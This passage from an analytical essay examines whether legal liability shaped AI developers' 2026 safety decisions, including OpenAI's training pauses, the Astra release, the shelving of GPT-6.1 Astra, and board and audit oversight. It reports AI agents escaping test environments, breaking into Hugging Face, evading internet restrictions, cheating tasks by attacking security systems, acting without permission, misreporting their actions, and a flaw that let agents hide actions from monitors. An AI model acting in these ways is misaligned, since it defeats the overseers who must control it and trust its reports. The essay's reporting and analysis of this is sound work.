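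Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company argued that stopping alone while less careful competitors carried on would not make the world safer. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasoning at length.

California's law may have encouraged both the weaker promise and the explanation. Because SB 53 lets the state penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would want to soften an unqualified promise to pause. The law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, although Anthropic had explained earlier revisions too.

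Competition is at least as good an explanation for the rewrite. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every eight minutes. Pausing for a month could have cost it far more than the penalty. The directors had a more personal reason to prefer a promise the company was sure to keep, because knowingly breaking one could now count as bad faith. If this reason influenced the rewrite at all, exposure to liability helped make the written policy less strict.

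### Why OpenAI paused in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each use before allowing it to resume.

Separately, OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model it was preparing, suggested that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it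 had come to the night before.

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

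OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the tests of Astra as its reasons and did not mention lawsuits. The changes it described were expensive. Its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone. A company that only wanted a better record could have spent much less.

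Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests other pressures on OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected share sales at the time. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but he also thought more researchers would have left without a pause.

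Freedman's explanation is plausible because a developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. The share sale is harder to interpret because a company planning one wants to avoid another embarrassing accident and will have to describe its safety practices to investors, but it also wants new products and revenue. OpenAI later ruled out a listing in 2026.

The lawsuits against Altman are a weaker explanation for this pause. The families had sued over ChatGPT's conversations with vulnerable users, and Florida's complaint dealt with similar harms. Stopping AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers would do little to answer those claims. But the Hugging Face attack created a new kind of exposure. Executives who knew what the agents had done and let the same work continue unchanged would have found it much harder to call a second attack unforeseeable.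 From July on, legal caution and ordinary concern about safety were reasons for much the same decisions.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed its Astra model for a few weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level after all. It released the model two days later, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026).

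OpenAI justified the release by describing safeguards that it believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra's full hacking abilities.

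The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results from another set of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results could be correct. But if Astra later caused harm, the executives who approved its release would have to explain why they relied on the tests they chose.

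OpenAI did change the release decision itself by delaying and restricting the model. Its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI applied that requirement to its own product despite the drawbacks. The framework also let the company decide when the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI delayed a model that might be above its danger level by nearly four weeks, whereas the chief executive in the invented case refused a two-week delay for a model just below the danger level.

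The families suing Altman allege that in 2024, before any of them had sued, OpenAI squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. If that is true, the company behaved more cautiously in 2026. But this is weak evidence that liability changed its behavior, because Astra was a much more dangerous model and OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

### The September pause and Florida's request

On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

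That response looks slow compared with the procedure OpenAI had described in August. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. OpenAI may have put this alert in a lower category, or staff may have had trouble working out what had happened. A plaintiff's lawyer would still ask why a rule barely a month old had not stopped the run sooner.

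OpenAI then announced on Friday, September 25, that it had halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one incident, agents took publicly available information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. By the newspaper's count, this was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and both followed incidents involving its agents.

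Florida asked for its injunction on the following Monday, so the request can't have caused the pause. OpenAI cited the pause in its reply the same day, and its spokesman argued for rules covering the whole industry rather than just one company. The pause was a convenient answer, since a judge has less reason to forbid something the defendant has already stopped.

The possibility of legal action could still have influenced OpenAI. Florida's lawsuit was almost four months old, and WLRN reports that earlier in September the state's attorney general had called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to pause. An agent had just escaped onto the internet despite the company's August safeguards, and OpenAI had to admit to federal agencies what other agents had done.

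OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after Florida's request, and disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had blocked internet access and tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Florida wanted an independent third party to approve any new development, but the checks OpenAI described were internal.

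Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the request named Altman personally. It was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the threat of an injunction had frightened Altman, he might have kept the pause in place until the judge ruled. He may instead have thought that the new safeguards were good enough or that Florida would lose. The Florida statute provides for statewide injunctions, and it is doubtful that a judge there could stop OpenAI from training a model elsewhere.

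### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release an improved version of Astra in October. The model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This model was different from the one that had reached the public chatbot.

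The news came out on the day Florida filed its request. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents later that week. It is unclear whether OpenAI made its decision before it knew about Florida's request. But Jain described results from a series of internal tests, so the decision is unlikely to have been a sudden reaction to the filing.

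The decision also had a commercial cost. Anthropic released a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day. OpenAI held back its launch for more than two weeks in circumstances similar to those in the invented case, where the chief executive refused to wait when a competitor was about to launch.

There is also an ordinary commercial explanation, which is that customers don't want software that ignores the limits they set and misreports its work. Jain said OpenAI had also tried to fix "model laziness", a tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and that making a model more persistent could make it more likely to overstep. A model that oversteps might be both unsafe and hard to sell. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it had not written off the whole investment.

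This is still the best example of a developer's safety tests changing a release decision. Jain's job is similar to that of the head of safety in the hypothetical case, and her team's findings evidently influenced the decision. Her account doesn't show who made the final decision, or whether the company would have made the same choice if the model had been dangerous but pleasant to use.

### Anthropic and Meta

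In July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

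The families and Florida had sued Altman, not the leaders of Anthropic, and Altman's company took the more drastic step. This fits the theory that personal liability makes executives more cautious, but differences between the accidents could also explain it. According to Axios, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. OpenAI also had a new model that might have reached the company's highest danger level. A comparison of only two companies with so many differences can't settle much.

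Meta's delay is even harder to attribute to the recent suits over chatbots. Its leaders had settled the Cambridge Analytica case in 2025 and had to consider investors, regulators and the accidents at competitors. Zuckerberg also had little reason to fear dismissal for releasing the model on time, because he controlled the shareholder votes.

### Committees, officers and auditors

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied give a baseline for who oversees safety. The table shows the percentage scores they gave five frontier developers. They appear to have scored Anthropic's policy from before the February rewrite.

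| Developer | Board-level risk committee | Executive in charge of risk | Internal audit | Outside audit or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 90 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | 10 or less | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| xAI | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company with a good committee that it never mentioned would score badly. Most of the 12 companies' frameworks set out a clear procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but few provided for anyone independent to challenge the decision. This gap is surprising because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have used risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Developers could copy these roles, whereas they may have to invent better ways of measuring what a model can do.

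Under Anthropic's framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models. Staff could anonymously report policy violations to the officer, and the company was to set up a way to send complaints about the officer to the board. OpenAI had no equivalent executive, but its Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results and made recommendations. OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without the group, and the board's safety committee could then reverse those decisions.

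Some of these arrangements have since become stronger. Stelling and colleagues found no designated risk committee in Anthropic's framework, but by the time the company filed to sell shares, its board had a safety and risk committee. Anthropic may have created the committee because investors would expect it, because its directors wanted protection from oversight claims, or because the board thought it useful.

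The cause is clearer at OpenAI, which accepted the safety committee's power to halt a release as one of the conditions that two attorneys general set for its restructuring. Legal pressure therefore changed who can stop a model's release. The pressure worked because OpenAI needed the two officials' cooperation, and it did not depend on any executive fearing personal losses in a lawsuit.

Outside evaluators can also tell a company about flaws it missed before it makes a decision, which improves the process even if the company controls the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified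 this.

An audit can be much less useful. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Such a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a release report without assessing whether they should have signed it. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

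The White House accord of September 2026 could fill some of these gaps. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. It calls for a board committee and for internal and external auditors to assess safety. That would be a large formal change for Meta and xAI, whose frameworks scored close to zero on oversight. AP describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, so an executive who ignores it faces no direct penalty. An executive would face a more serious legal problem for telling investors that an auditor had approved the company's safeguards when no auditor had examined them.

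Whether the auditors and committees have any practical effect will depend on what they can see and when. If a head of safety asks to delay a launch by two weeks, an auditor who receives the test results a week before the launch date might help her get the delay, but one who reviews the file the following spring can only report that she asked.

### What executives have said about their reasons

OpenAI gave no legal reason in either of its longer posts on the August pause and the release of Astra. This does not show that liability played no part in its decisions, because executives usually discuss liability with lawyers, and those conversations are probably privileged. A company that said it had delayed a model for fear of being sued would also give plaintiffs a statement to use against it. Executives have good reason to talk about safety publicly whether or not they are worried about liability.

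The posts also leave out who approved the release. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, which is normal in a company announcement but doesn't identify which executives believed this or what they had read. If Astra helped a criminal attack the hospital, the patient's family would have to connect a particular person to the decision, and the posts would give them little help.

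Anthropic's disclosure of rising directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs relates a little more directly to executives' exposure. But the company bears this cost, and the disclosure does not show that any executive thought about being sued when deciding on a release. Anthropic's directors may have become more cautious about what they signed but not about which models they approved.

Some executives' public remarks suggest that fear of lawsuits has not been their main concern. Florida's request for an injunction relied on quotations from OpenAI's leaders, including Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board. He had said that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Because he said this publicly, it would be hard for the other directors to claim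 later that nobody had warned them.

Altman made a similar statement to the United Nations Security Council in the week before Florida's request, saying that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. He may have been sincere, or he may have been trying to win rules that would bind his competitors too. Either way, he had proposed a stricter standard for himself than Delaware's courts would apply. OpenAI resumed training little more than a week later, and a lawyer questioning him about that decision would probably begin by asking what case OpenAI had made that people could control the models.
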